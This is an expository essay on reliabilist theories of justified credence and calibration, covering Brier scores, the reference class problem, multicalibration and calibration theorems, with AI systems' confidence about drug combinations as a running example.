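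Jarrett Leplin and Peter Graham judge a process by how well it works in *normal conditions*. The normal conditions for perception do not include demons, so Ben's perceptual beliefs are justified although his actual conditions are hostile. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't make our world the standard for everyone else's. The meaning of "normal" is less clear. Graham relies on an account in which a faculty's function depends on its history. This works well if the demon captured Ben last week, but if the demon created him from nothing, his perception may have no history of working properly.

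Some reliabilists accept that Ben is unjustified and say he is only blameless, since he cannot discover the deception. Timothy Williamson offers a reason to treat him differently from Gwen. He holds that a person's evidence is what she knows, so Ben, who knows less, has less evidence. But blamelessness does not explain everything that seems right about Ben. Suppose a neighbour in the same world believes whatever he wishes were true and cannot help it. Neither man is to blame, and both are mostly wrong, but Ben seems to be thinking better. Lyons can account for part of the difference, because Ben's inferences are conditionally reliable, meaning that they would lead to the truth if his premises were true. This does not cover the beliefs Ben gets directly from looking.

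An answer to the objection about Norman may not answer the one about Ben. A no-defeater condition or a primal-system requirement reduces the number of beliefs that count as justified, so neither can make Ben's beliefs justified. Judging reliability by normal conditions can do so, but it does not by itself exclude Norman's beliefs, because his clairvoyance may work well in normal conditions.

Comesaña's "evidentialist reliabilism" addresses both cases. It requires that a belief be based on evidence, and that forming that type of belief on that type of evidence be reliable in the actual world. Norman has no evidence, so his belief is unjustified. Ben's belief is justified because he bases it on the evidence of his senses, which is reliable in the actual world. The drawback is that Comesaña explains justification partly in terms of evidence, which Goldman had tried to avoid. In 2011 Goldman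 suggested that reliabilists could treat the experiences and beliefs that are inputs to belief-forming processes as evidence. They would then have to explain why Norman's clairvoyance has no such input.

### From belief to credence

These theories all concern whether a person is justified in *believing* something. Goldman recognised that justification comes in degrees. In his example, Jones believes that he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is more justified if he had a good look from thirty yards than if he caught a brief glimpse from far away, because long looks produce fewer mistakes than glimpses.

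But having more justification for a belief is not the same as being justified in a higher credence. Suppose that 70% of the beliefs that Jones forms from such glimpses are true. Under Goldman's clauses, whether Jones is justified in believing that he saw a goat depends on whether 70% is reliable enough. The clauses can't be used directly to determine whether his credence should be 0.7, because they measure a process by the share of its outputs that are true, and a credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false. Beddor notes that standard reliabilist theories usually don't cover when a credence is justified. So even a reliabilist who knew exactly how often the drug system was right would need a further theory to determine whether its 90% was justified.

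## Calibration as reliability for degrees of confidence

In an example from Pettigrew's *What is justified credence?* (2018), Aafira and Halim are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira has noticed that about 90% of days like today are followed by a sunny day, while Halim simply wants sunshine. Only Aafira's credence seems justified.

A reliabilist would like to say that her method is reliable and his isn't, but Goldman measured a method's reliability by its share of true outputs, which doesn't work for credences. Tang shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that it doesn't help to count a credence as a success whenever the claim it concerns is true. Suppose it rains on 90% of days in a city, and a resident who knows this has a credence of 0.51 in rain every day. Nine in ten of the resident's credences concern something true, but all of them are far too low.

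### Dunn's calibrated processes

Frank Ramsey suggested judging a habit of thought by how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, turns this into a definition. A process is well calibrated if, for every credence x that it produces, the share of true claims among those held at x is about x. This share is calculated over the claims for which the process produces credence x, both in the actual world and in situations that could easily have arisen.

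Dunn includes nearby situations because a method's actual record can be good by luck. He imagines a professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students who ask him a question each day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. Jane believes whatever he tells her, and by chance she has always been second, fourth or sixth. All her beliefs formed this way are true, but her method isn't reliable, since she could easily have arrived one place earlier. To evaluate the method, Dunn varies Jane's place in the queue but keeps the professor's pattern fixed, because the pattern isn't accidental. He admits that the line between accidental and non-accidental patterns is vague.

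Goldman considered calibration in 1986 and rejected it. If 70% of the claims a person has opinions about are true, she can be perfectly calibrated by giving each a credence of 0.7, and he thought it absurd to call that perfectly reliable. Dunn replies that the 70% is probably a coincidence, in which case her credence would no longer match the proportion of true claims in nearby situations. But the match is stable for a person who also has a credence in the denial of every claim she considers. Exactly half of those claims are true, so she can always achieve perfect calibration by giving everything 0.5. Dunn accepts that she is reliable. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running towards him and believes only that there either is or is not a tiger, which is a serious problem but not one of reliability.

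### Tang's grounds

Tang thinks calibration is too weak a condition for justification. A forecaster who knows it rains on 20% of days could forecast a 20% chance of rain every morning without looking at the weather data. She would be well calibrated, but her credence of 0.2 would not be justified if she ignored strong evidence of rain.

He therefore looks at the ground for a credence, meaning the experience, memory or other mental state on which the person bases it. On his account, a credence of x is justified if it meets two conditions:

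1. The objective probability that the claim is true, given the ground, is about x.
2. The person has no more inclusive ground that makes the probability noticeably different from x.

The second condition rules out the forecaster's 0.2, because her more inclusive ground contains the evidence of rain.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a frequency over a hypothetical run of similar cases, not physical chance. In his example, Jack asserts something he knows to be true 60% of the time and something he knows to be false the other 40%. If an assertion concerns something already settled, the physical chance that it is true might be 1 or 0. But a listener who knows only Jack's habits should have a credence of 0.6 in it, which is the frequency of truth among Jack's assertions. Tang still has to say which cases count as similar, a difficult question for every version of reliabilism.

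### Why the two accounts agree

Pettigrew argues that, with some repairs, Dunn's account and Tang's pick out the same credences. The argument depends on describing processes very narrowly. Take the process of giving a claim the credence x on ground g. It only ever produces one number, so it is well calibrated if the claim is true in a share x of the nearby situations in which the person has g. On Tang's understanding of probability, that share is roughly the probability of the claim given g. Dunn's test has therefore become Tang's first condition. (Dunn himself claims only to define reliability, and suspects that justification requires other virtues too.)

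Pettigrew drops Tang's second condition. Suppose two people know that a fair die landed on 2 or 3. The first heard exactly that, while the second heard separately that the number was less than 4 and that it was greater than 1. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the die being fair. Only the second person violates Tang's second condition, because "less than 4" on its own gives an even number a probability of one third. Since both people end up with the same information, it is hard to see why only one of them should fail the condition.

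Pettigrew instead calls a credence doxastically justified if it matches the probability given the ground the person used, and propositionally justified if it matches the probability given everything she has to go on. The forecaster's 0.2 is then doxastically but not propositionally justified. This departs from the usual definition, under which doxastic justification requires propositional justification. It also means the credence Tang wanted to exclude still counts as justified in one sense.

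### Measuring calibration and accuracy

To measure calibration on a set of N claims with known answers, sort the claims into groups by confidence. Suppose group j contains n_j claims, all held at confidence b_j, and a share r_j of them are true. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (n_j / N) × |r_j − b_j|.

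Few claims have exactly the same stated confidence, so researchers usually group claims into ranges such as 80% to 90%. The measured calibration then depends partly on the ranges they choose.

The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no groups. It compares the confidence b_i in each claim with t_i, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum over claims of (b_i − t_i)².

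Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Calibration error and the Brier score can rank systems differently. Suppose two AI systems each assess 100 statements that a pair of drugs is safe to combine, and half of the statements are true. System A says 50% every time. Its calibration error is 0, since half the statements are true, and its Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25. System B says 90% for 50 statements, of which 40 are true, and 10% for the other 50, of which 10 are true. In each group its confidence differs from the share of statements that are true by ten percentage points, so its calibration error is 0.1. But its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.17, which is lower, and therefore better, than A's.

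The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts. If r is the share of all the claims that are true, then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + base uncertainty, where

- the calibration term is the sum of (n_j / N) × (r_j − b_j)²,
- resolution is the sum of (n_j / N) × (r_j − r)²,
- base uncertainty is r × (1 − r).

Resolution measures how well the confidence levels separate true claims from false ones. Base uncertainty depends only on the questions and is greatest when half the claims are true.

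| System | Calibration error | Calibration term | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, corrected to 80% or 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

B is overconfident, but someone who knew this could read its 90% as 80% and its 10% as 20%, which gives the last row. This kind of correction wouldn't help with A, because A gives the same figure for safe and dangerous combinations. The medical models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested had a milder form of A's fault, since their stated figures barely differed between right and wrong answers.

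Dunn discusses a similar case. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a broken finger. One test gives every patient a 0.7 probability of a break. Another also takes account of pain. It gives 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, of whom 45 have a break, and 0.5 to the other 50, of whom 25 do. Both tests are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.17 against 0.21), and any doctor would prefer it. Dunn says that the tests are equally reliable and that the second is more informative. That is a reasonable use of "reliable", but someone who asks only whether a source is reliable in this sense also needs to know how informative it is.

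### Why squared error rewards honesty

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if a person expects her best score from reporting her actual credence, and a worse one from reporting anything else. The Brier score has this property. Suppose that a claim has probability p and someone reports x. With probability p the claim is true and her penalty is (1 − x)². Otherwise it is false and her penalty is x². Her expected penalty is

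p × (1 − x)² + (1 − p) × x² = (x − p)² + p × (1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect the second term on the right. The first term is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.7, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1.

This result depends on squaring the error. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so the rule would encourage people to exaggerate their confidence. Calibration error has a different weakness, which is that it does not penalise someone for withholding what she knows. B's makers could get a calibration error of zero on the 100 statements by making B say 50% every time.

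### Why calibration should matter

Pettigrew complains that neither Dunn nor Tang explains why anyone should want justified credences as they define them. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who have an opinion on the matter. Nobody would think that match made the credence better, so Dunn and Tang need to explain why matching the frequency of truth does.

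The reply that calibration is valuable in itself fails. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a truth and 0.01 in its denial is nearly right about both, but her two credences taken together are not perfectly calibrated. They would have been if she had assigned 0.5 to each claim.

Pettigrew answers that we value accuracy, that is, having high credences in truths and low credences in falsehoods. On his account, a credence is justified if no other credence has noticeably higher expected accuracy, given the person's ground. If the measure of accuracy is strictly proper, the best credence is the probability of the claim given that ground, as the formula above shows. So he justifies the same credences as Dunn and Tang, but he can explain why matching the probability is worthwhile. Aafira should be 90% confident because, given what she has observed, any other credence would be less accurate on average.

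The same approach gives a threshold for all-or-nothing belief, which Goldman had left vague. Suppose believing a truth has value R, believing a falsehood has value −W, and suspending judgement has value 0. Belief then has a positive expected value if the claim's probability is above W / (R + W). If believing a falsehood is four times as bad as believing a truth is good, the threshold is 0.8. The threshold depends on how much the person dislikes being wrong relative to how much she values being right, whereas her ground determines the claim's probability.

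Dunn has a good objection to equating reliability with average accuracy. A birdwatcher might have a credence of 0.95 that she is seeing a blue jay whenever she sees a blue patch in a tree, and be right 95% of the time. When she sees a red patch, her credence that it is a cardinal is only 0.7, because berries are also red, and she is right 70% of the time. Both habits seem fine. Her friend sees the same blue patches but has a credence of only 0.6 in a blue jay, which is much too cautious. Yet the friend's average Brier score is 0.17, while the birdwatcher's score for cardinals is 0.21. If lower scores meant more justification, the friend's credence in blue jays would be better justified than the birdwatcher's credence in cardinals, even though hers fits her evidence exactly.

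Pettigrew's account avoids this result because it compares each credence only with others that a person could base on the same ground. A credence of 0.7 is the best one available for a red patch, but a credence of 0.6 is not the best one available for a blue patch.

### Matching by luck

In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña argues that a credence can match the relevant probability and still be unjustified. Suppose that 30% of leaves with a certain shape come from oaks. A man who knows nothing about botany sees such a leaf and, because of its shape, happens to be 30% confident that it comes from an oak. He satisfies the definition, but only by luck. Halim would be lucky in the same way if he moved to a place where nine days in ten are sunny and kept wishing for sun every day, because his 90% would then match how often his wishes come true.

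A reliabilist can answer part of this objection by describing the man's process more broadly. If he makes up numbers for leaves of all shapes, most of them will be wrong, and he is badly calibrated by Dunn's original definition. Pettigrew's narrow description rules out this defence because it covers only the process that gives 30% to this shape. The broader description also doesn't help with someone born with a fixed tendency to give the right number for each leaf shape. Such a person is like Norman, the clairvoyant, but produces credences.

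Comesaña considers the reply that the man must also appreciate how leaf shape is connected with oaks. But this appreciation would have to be justified too, so the regress of reasons would start again.

Comesaña also describes an environment in which evolution pushes members of the same bird species towards different colours. There, each black raven someone sees makes it less probable that all ravens are black. He thinks an observer who doesn't know this would be irrational to lose confidence that all ravens are black as she sees more black ones. More generally, he holds that frequencies depend on how the world happens to be, and a person can rationally match her confidence to them only after learning about them.

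Comesaña concludes that the probability in the definition must be *evidential*, meaning the degree of confidence that the evidence makes rational. This removes the counterexamples, but he acknowledges that it gives up Goldman's aim of explaining justification without terms that already imply justification. He also doesn't say how to calculate evidential probabilities, which Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to define from the form of sentences alone.

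Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, proposes a smaller change to Tang's account. He argues that the account does not properly explain degrees of justification, and suggests that a person's own perspective can strengthen the justification of a credence as well as defeat it. On that view, a botanist who knows the figures for oak leaves could be better justified in her 30% confidence than the lucky man is in his, even though both match the frequency.

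### Where starting credences come from

Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability and that she should *conditionalise*, or learn from evidence by the usual rule that Jeffrey generalised. How far evidence should move her then depends on her starting credences, or priors. The laws of probability allow very different priors, as with the system that answered ten questions correctly, so Bayesians face the problem of the priors, which is to say which priors are justified.

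Beddor gives the example of Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. Ira obeys the laws of probability, because he gives the denial a credence of 0. If he conditionalises, no evidence consistent with his belief will change his mind. Subjective Bayesians have to call him rational. Forbidding certainty about such matters doesn't help much, since he could start at 0.99 instead. Another rule is to spread confidence evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how people divide them. Beddor also thinks this rule leads to scepticism, because it gives elaborate deceptions no less probability than the ordinary world.

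His own answer is that a starting credence is justified only if it is reliable enough, whether or not the person can prove that it is. He measures reliability by average accuracy over relevantly similar situations, where accuracy is 1 minus the squared error. Suppose there are only two such situations, one rainy and one sunny. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 when it rains and 0.19 when it is sunny, for an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 has accuracies of 0.36 and 0.96, for an average of 0.66, so it is more reliable. The best credence is 0.5, with an average of 0.75. In general, the most reliable credence in a claim equals the share of the relevantly similar situations in which the claim is true.

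Beddor can then fault Ira's credence for being as unreliable as it could be, since the moon is not made of cheese in a world like ours or in similar worlds. The same goes for someone who becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green with each green emerald she sees, provided that nature is regular. Beddor's test also supports the reliabilist's reply to White about the perfect fake.

The proviso about nature will disappoint a follower of Hume, because Beddor shows only that inductive starting credences, like Gwen's beliefs, are justified if the world suits them.

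A technical problem also arises if every relevantly similar situation counts equally and the others don't count at all. The most reliable starting credences then give zero to everything outside that set. A person with those credences would be certain from the start that no demon is deceiving her, and conditionalising can never raise a credence of zero. Beddor mentions a version in which more distant situations count for less, which would avoid the problem if every possibility got some weight.

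### When updating is the most reliable policy

If Beddor applied the same test to the credences people have after learning something, it would penalise learning. Suppose that it is raining in half of the relevantly similar situations and that a woman starts with a credence of 0.5 in rain. She looks out of the window and it appears wet. Such appearances are right 90% of the time, so her credence should rise to 0.9. But across all the situations, including the dry ones, a credence of 0.9 scores only 0.59 on average, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.75.

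Beddor therefore evaluates policies for changing one's mind by the accuracy of the credences they produce in each situation. If she ignores the window, her accuracy averages 0.75. If she moves to 0.9 when it looks wet and to 0.1 when it looks dry, it averages 0.91. If she becomes certain of whichever it looks like, it averages 0.90. A policy of always being certain of the truth would score 1, but she can't follow it because she has to respond the same way whenever she learns the same thing.

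Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that, under certain conditions, a person will expect conditionalising to be more accurate than any other policy open to her. But her expectations might be badly wrong. Beddor replaces them with the actual distribution of similar situations, and shows that conditionalising is the most reliable policy if all of the following hold:

- her starting credences are themselves the most reliable ones,
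- accuracy has a strictly proper measure,
- she learns only truths, and whenever she learns something, she also learns that she has learned it.

Conditionalising is nearly the best policy if her starting credences are slightly off, but it can be very unreliable if they are as bad as Ira's. In that case, she would do better to update as someone with sensible starting credences would. If she can learn something without learning that she has learned it, philosophers disagree about which policies she can follow, and so about which is best.

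This gives reliabilists a better account of defeaters. In Beddor's example, Art is looking at a blue sculpture. The curator tells him, mistakenly, that it is white and that hidden lights make it look blue, but Art ignores her. His eyesight is reliable, so he raises the same problem for simple reliabilism as Jones, who ignored his parents. But before the curator spoke, Art presumably had a low credence that the sculpture was blue given that a curator would say such a thing. If so, by staying confident he fails to conditionalise and falls short of the most reliable policy. Otherwise, his starting credences were poor. If he then learned that the curator had confused two sculptures, conditionalising could restore his confidence, so the case that was a problem for Goldman's clause about defeaters is no special difficulty here.

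### How reliable is reliable enough?

Beddor measures reliability by average accuracy, so he has to answer Dunn's birdwatcher case. He suggests that the threshold for a justified credence is the highest score the person can achieve on the topic. The birdwatcher's 0.7 for cardinals then passes, and her friend's 0.6 for blue jays fails if he can do better.

Tang had already criticised a similar proposal. He describes someone who knows that q is false, and that q would be true if p were, but who cannot infer that p is false and so has a low credence that it is. She may be using the best method she is capable of, but it seems wrong to call her credence perfectly justified. If we counted every possible method as available to her, almost nobody's credences would be justified, because a method that always finds the truth is possible. Beddor allows that a person with limited abilities can be justified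 while falling short of the ideal. This may be right, but it makes justification less useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on her.

Goldman's benevolent demon is a problem for Beddor's measure too. If a demon made Ira's strange credences accurate in his own world and every nearby one, they would be reliable by that measure. Beddor leaves open whether to accept that they are justified or to judge them by their reliability in normal conditions instead.

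A practical objection applies to all four accounts. Clifton, in *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, points out that a person usually doesn't know the objective probabilities, so a rule to match them gives her no guidance. She can, however, work out in advance how well a method would do across a range of candidate probabilities, and Clifton proposes judging the method by that. She then has to choose how to combine the results, for example by taking the method's average error over the range or its worst error. She can also include an expert's prior opinion, but this improves her estimate only if the expert is reliable enough.

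The drawback is that justification becomes relative to these choices. Suppose that the system that answered ten questions correctly could have any success rate from 0 to 1, and that its answers are independent. The method with the smallest average squared error gives a credence of 11/12, or about 0.92, that the next answer will be right. The method with the smallest worst-case error gives about 0.88. On Clifton's account, each figure is justified relative to its own measure, and Clifton suggests that experience with similar problems can help us choose between the measures.

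## What a track record says about the next answer

Suppose somebody has checked 1,000 answers to which an AI system gave a confidence of 90%, and 900 were right. The system is perfectly calibrated at that level. The user now asks it about her two drugs, and it again gives a confidence of 90%. But only 100 of the 1,000 answers were about medicine, and the system got 60 of those right.

| Answers given at 90% | Number | Right | Share right |
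|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Medical | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Non-medical | 900 | 840 | 93% |

The new answer is a medical one, so the same record seems to support both 90%, the system's accuracy on all questions, and 60%, its accuracy on medical questions. Bad luck doesn't explain the difference, because a system that was really right 90% of the time on medical questions would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of getting 60 or fewer right out of 100.

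The user should prefer 60% to 90%, but she could narrow the class further. Suppose that five of the medical answers were about drug combinations and three of those were right. A system that was right 90% of the time would get three or fewer right in about 8% of such samples, so she can learn little from these five answers. Her own two drugs may not appear in the record at all. As she narrows the class, the cases in it become more like hers, but there are fewer of them.

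### Choosing a reference class

A *reference class* is the set of cases over which we count a frequency. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable figures, which here would be the medical answers. When two classes overlap and neither contains the other, his advice doesn't settle which one to use.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, discuss an example of this from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The probability that he did not pay is 0.99 if we count everyone, 0.1 if we count scouts and 0.33 if we count Canadians. The narrowest class contains only Alfred, and we don't know whether he paid.

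Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of this problem affect not only the definition of probability as frequency but also the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a patient's probability a credence doesn't help, because we still have to decide which facts about other patients should constrain it.

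The choice of class can also make a careful method look worse than a careless one. Comesaña's *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?* discusses an example from Jonathan Adler in which exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. Smith plays a video game and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 99.9% of the time. Jones tests each widget with a detector and is right 99.7% of the time. Adler still thinks Jones is better justified.

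Jones's two stamps differ in reliability, so her overall accuracy of 99.7% is the wrong figure for either one. If she is equally likely to make a mistake on a good widget and a defective one, only about three in a million of the widgets she stamps "OK" are defective, compared with one in a thousand of those Smith stamps "OK". When she stamps a widget "Defective", she is right only a quarter of the time.

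### The generality problem

Reliabilists face the same difficulty in the generality problem, which Goldman's theory left open. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees that there is a maple tree near the house. The process in her eyes and brain belongs to endlessly many types, each with its own success rate. It is a case of vision, of judging trees by leaf shape, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type is usually unreliable, but Smith can see through this obstruction because it is a pane of glass.

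Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must pick the type by a general rule, not case by case. The rule must lead to sensible conclusions about which beliefs are justified. And it must not assume what reliabilism is supposed to explain, as it would if the only types were "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". They argue that everyday types such as "a quick glance" fail, because a glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. They argue that scientific types fail too, because several sciences classify the same events in different ways. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

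The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts since then. Jack Lyons classifies a process by the full set of psychological algorithms that produced the belief, together with conditions that affect how they work, such as the lighting. Erik Olsson relies on how people ordinarily describe things. People shown a picture of a labrador overwhelmingly call it a dog, not an animal or a labrador, and Martin Jönsson found similar agreement when people described how someone had reached a belief. Most people would probably say that our user "asked a chatbot". But that description covers systems and topics with very different success rates, and people's agreement on it doesn't show that its success rate is the one she needs.

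Goldman replies that we often call a process reliable without being able to say exactly what it is. If Henry watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots, he seems entitled to conclude that she has some reliable way of shooting. But to judge whether she will make a shot from the halfway line, he needs to know what her success depends on.

### Letting the ground fix the process

Comesaña thinks the solution lies in the grounds for a belief. Every theory needs the idea of basing a belief on something to deal with cases like Arthur's wishful thinking, so reliabilists can use it too. On Comesaña's view, the relevant type is *believing this claim on the basis of this evidence*. *What is justified credence?* adapted the idea to degrees of confidence.

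A user who has the whole record of the 1,000 answers can tell which frequency to use. The relevant frequency is 0.9 if she bases her credence only on the "90%" on her screen, and 0.6 if she also takes into account that the question is medical. She knows that the question is medical, so 0.6 fits her total evidence better.

One objection is that evidence can be too specific. Her full evidence includes the exact wording of her question and the answer, and perhaps nobody has had the same evidence before. Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, explains that if a process is so specific that it happens only once, asking whether it is reliable amounts to asking whether the belief is true. Comesaña can look at similar situations that might have arisen, but he then has to say which ones count as similar.

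Some claims are still a problem when we count those situations. If the two drugs are safe together, they are safe together in every situation much like ours. The process "believing that these two drugs are safe because a chatbot said so" would therefore never produce a false belief, however bad the chatbot was. To criticise the user's belief, we have to include other drugs and other questions, which means choosing a reference class again.

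Wallbridge adds an example in which Henry knows that he is driving through an area full of fake barns, but not that all the fakes are green and all the real barns are red. He sees a red barn and believes that it is a barn. His belief passes Comesaña's test because anything there that looks like a red barn is one, but Wallbridge says the belief is clearly unjustified. Wallbridge proposes that each reason behind a belief must be reliable separately, and looking like a barn is not a reliable sign of being a barn in that area. Alternatively, the belief may be unjustified because Henry ignored a defeater, his knowledge of the fakes. The example would then show that Comesaña's theory needs a condition about defeaters, not that it identifies the wrong process.

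Internalists face these difficulties too if they ever rely on a source's record. Bishop argues that the generality problem arises for anyone who justifies a belief by saying it came from a reliable process. That person has to explain why the reliability of this process matters, rather than that of the many others that could equally be said to have produced the belief. The user is in this position if she says she trusts the answer because the system is usually right.

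### Calibration on many groups at once

A system's developers can try to get the confidence right in many classes instead of choosing one. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call this *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A system is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if it is calibrated, within some tolerance, on every one of them. The classes may overlap, so the same question can count as medical, short and in Spanish.

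The concern behind multicalibration was fairness. Suppose a bank gives everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. Its predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they are much too low for the people who are very likely to repay. If a simple rule applied to the bank's data could identify those people, multicalibration would require the bank's predictions to be calibrated for them as well.

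The basic algorithm finds a group in which the stated confidence differs from the share of correct answers, corrects the confidence for that group, and repeats. In our example, it would lower the confidence from 90% to 60% for medical answers and raise it to 93% for the others, improving the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08. Every sufficiently large correction lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the process must stop.

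Multicalibration, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define it, requires a system to be calibrated only on groups that a limited computation can identify from the data beforehand. If we could choose groups after seeing the outcomes, we could put all the wrong answers in one group, and only perfect predictions would pass. In their example, the forecast for each of ten days is an 80% chance of rain in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on eight days in the first and two in the second. The first city's mayor could complain that the forecasts were too high on her two sunny days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance.

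The groups also have to be large enough to check. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each question would divide the questions into more than a million groups, and a record of 1,000 answers would leave almost all of them empty. Developers can also miss a group that matters, even if it is large enough to check. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) points out that multicalibration depends on groups identified before training, and it tries to find more groups from the way a model represents the data.

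Multicalibration is also limited by the computation it requires. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that achieving it is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, the standard problem of finding a rule that does slightly better than chance on noisy data whenever a much better rule exists. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) adds that when a question has more than two possible answers, the computation required can grow exponentially with their number.

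Roth and Tolbert use multicalibration to argue that the reference-class problem is less serious when there are many cases. Suppose one system gives 100 medical answers an average confidence of 90% and another gives the same answers an average of 60%. Whatever share of the answers is correct, at least one system's average must be off by at least 15 percentage points. Someone can check the answers, correct that system, and look for the next group of cases on which the two disagree.

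Roth and Tolbert estimate that, leaving aside constant factors, about 800 rounds and 34,000 checked cases would bring two models with Brier scores of at most 0.1 within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. So two well-tested models need not keep disagreeing about a large share of patients. But both might still give 60% confidence to every medical answer when only 20% of answers about drug combinations were correct, because the procedure stops once the models agree. Roth and Tolbert also accept that the procedure does not solve the problem for a single prediction, which is what the user cares about.

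### The forecaster who expects to be calibrated

Multicalibration needs a record to check against. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid proved a theorem that seems to establish more. It concerns a forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns whether it rained before making the next forecast. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning here that all his forecasts come from a single set of credences that obeys the laws of probability.

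Suppose we select some of the days by a rule that uses only information available before each day's weather is known, such as choosing Mondays, days after rain or days with a forecast of about 30%. Dawid proved that, for any such rule that keeps selecting days forever, the forecaster gives probability 1 to being calibrated on those days, meaning that his average forecast will converge to the share of them on which it rains.

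However, this certainty is based on his own starting credences, which the theorem assumes are the right ones for judging his future performance. Ira, who was sure that the moon is made of green cheese, could also be sure that events would prove him right.

Dawid thought that his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding. After many years, the maximum has exceeded his figure on 80% of days. An observer would advise him to raise his figures. But his original credences treated each day as an independent toss of a fair coin, so they imply that the 80% was an extraordinary accident with no bearing on tomorrow. If he corrects himself, he abandons the credences he started with. A coherent forecaster can therefore learn from his mistakes only in ways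 that his starting credences already allow for.

If a forecaster's starting credences give some weight to many models of the weather, and one of those models is true, then under fairly weak conditions his forecasts will become calibrated. In a familiar example, a forecaster starts by treating every long-run success rate as equally probable. After r successes in n trials, he gives success on the next trial a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2), which yields the earlier figure of 11/12 after ten correct answers. If the frequency of success converges, these forecasts will be calibrated over the whole sequence.

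Forecasts that are calibrated overall may still fail on selected cases. Suppose a system's mistakes come in runs, so that it is right 95% of the time after a right answer but only 45% of the time after a wrong one. Overall it is right 90% of the time, and the forecasts will settle at about 0.9. But someone who has just seen it make a mistake should have a credence of 0.45 in its next answer. Dawid points out that testing the cases after a success separately would reveal this kind of failure, whereas an ordinary calibration test would not.

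### Forecasting against a hostile sequence

Dawid wondered whether any coherent forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. He supposed that each day's chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. If the chance of rain were 80% whenever the forecast was 30%, for example, it would rain on about 80% of the days with that forecast.

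In a simpler version of the argument, it rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry whenever it is 50% or higher. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and at every level of confidence the forecast differs from how often it actually rains by at least that much. The argument works against any forecaster whose method produces a single forecast from the available information, because someone who knows the method can work out the forecast in advance.

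The weather does not respond to forecasts, but people can search for questions on which an AI system is confident and wrong, and then ask it more of them. A good record on ordinary questions gives no assurance about questions chosen this way.

Oakes's argument does not apply to a forecaster who uses randomness to choose each forecast. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that such a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence, even if the outcomes are chosen by an opponent who knows the method and all past forecasts. The result requires only that the opponent not know that day's forecast when choosing the outcome.

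A later, simpler version shows how this is possible. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. She looks back at how often it rained after each forecast. If the record for some forecast is exactly right, she uses that forecast again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, such as 40% and 50%, where it rained more often than forecast after the lower one and less often than forecast after the higher one. It cannot rain less often than a forecast of 0% or more often than a forecast of 100%, so the error must change direction somewhere in between.

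She then chooses between 40% and 50% at random. Rain makes the record for her chosen forecast worse if she chose 40% and better if she chose 50%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right odds, neither outcome does much harm to her record on average, and in the long run each forecast comes within about one step of the observed frequency. She can get as close as she likes by using finer steps.

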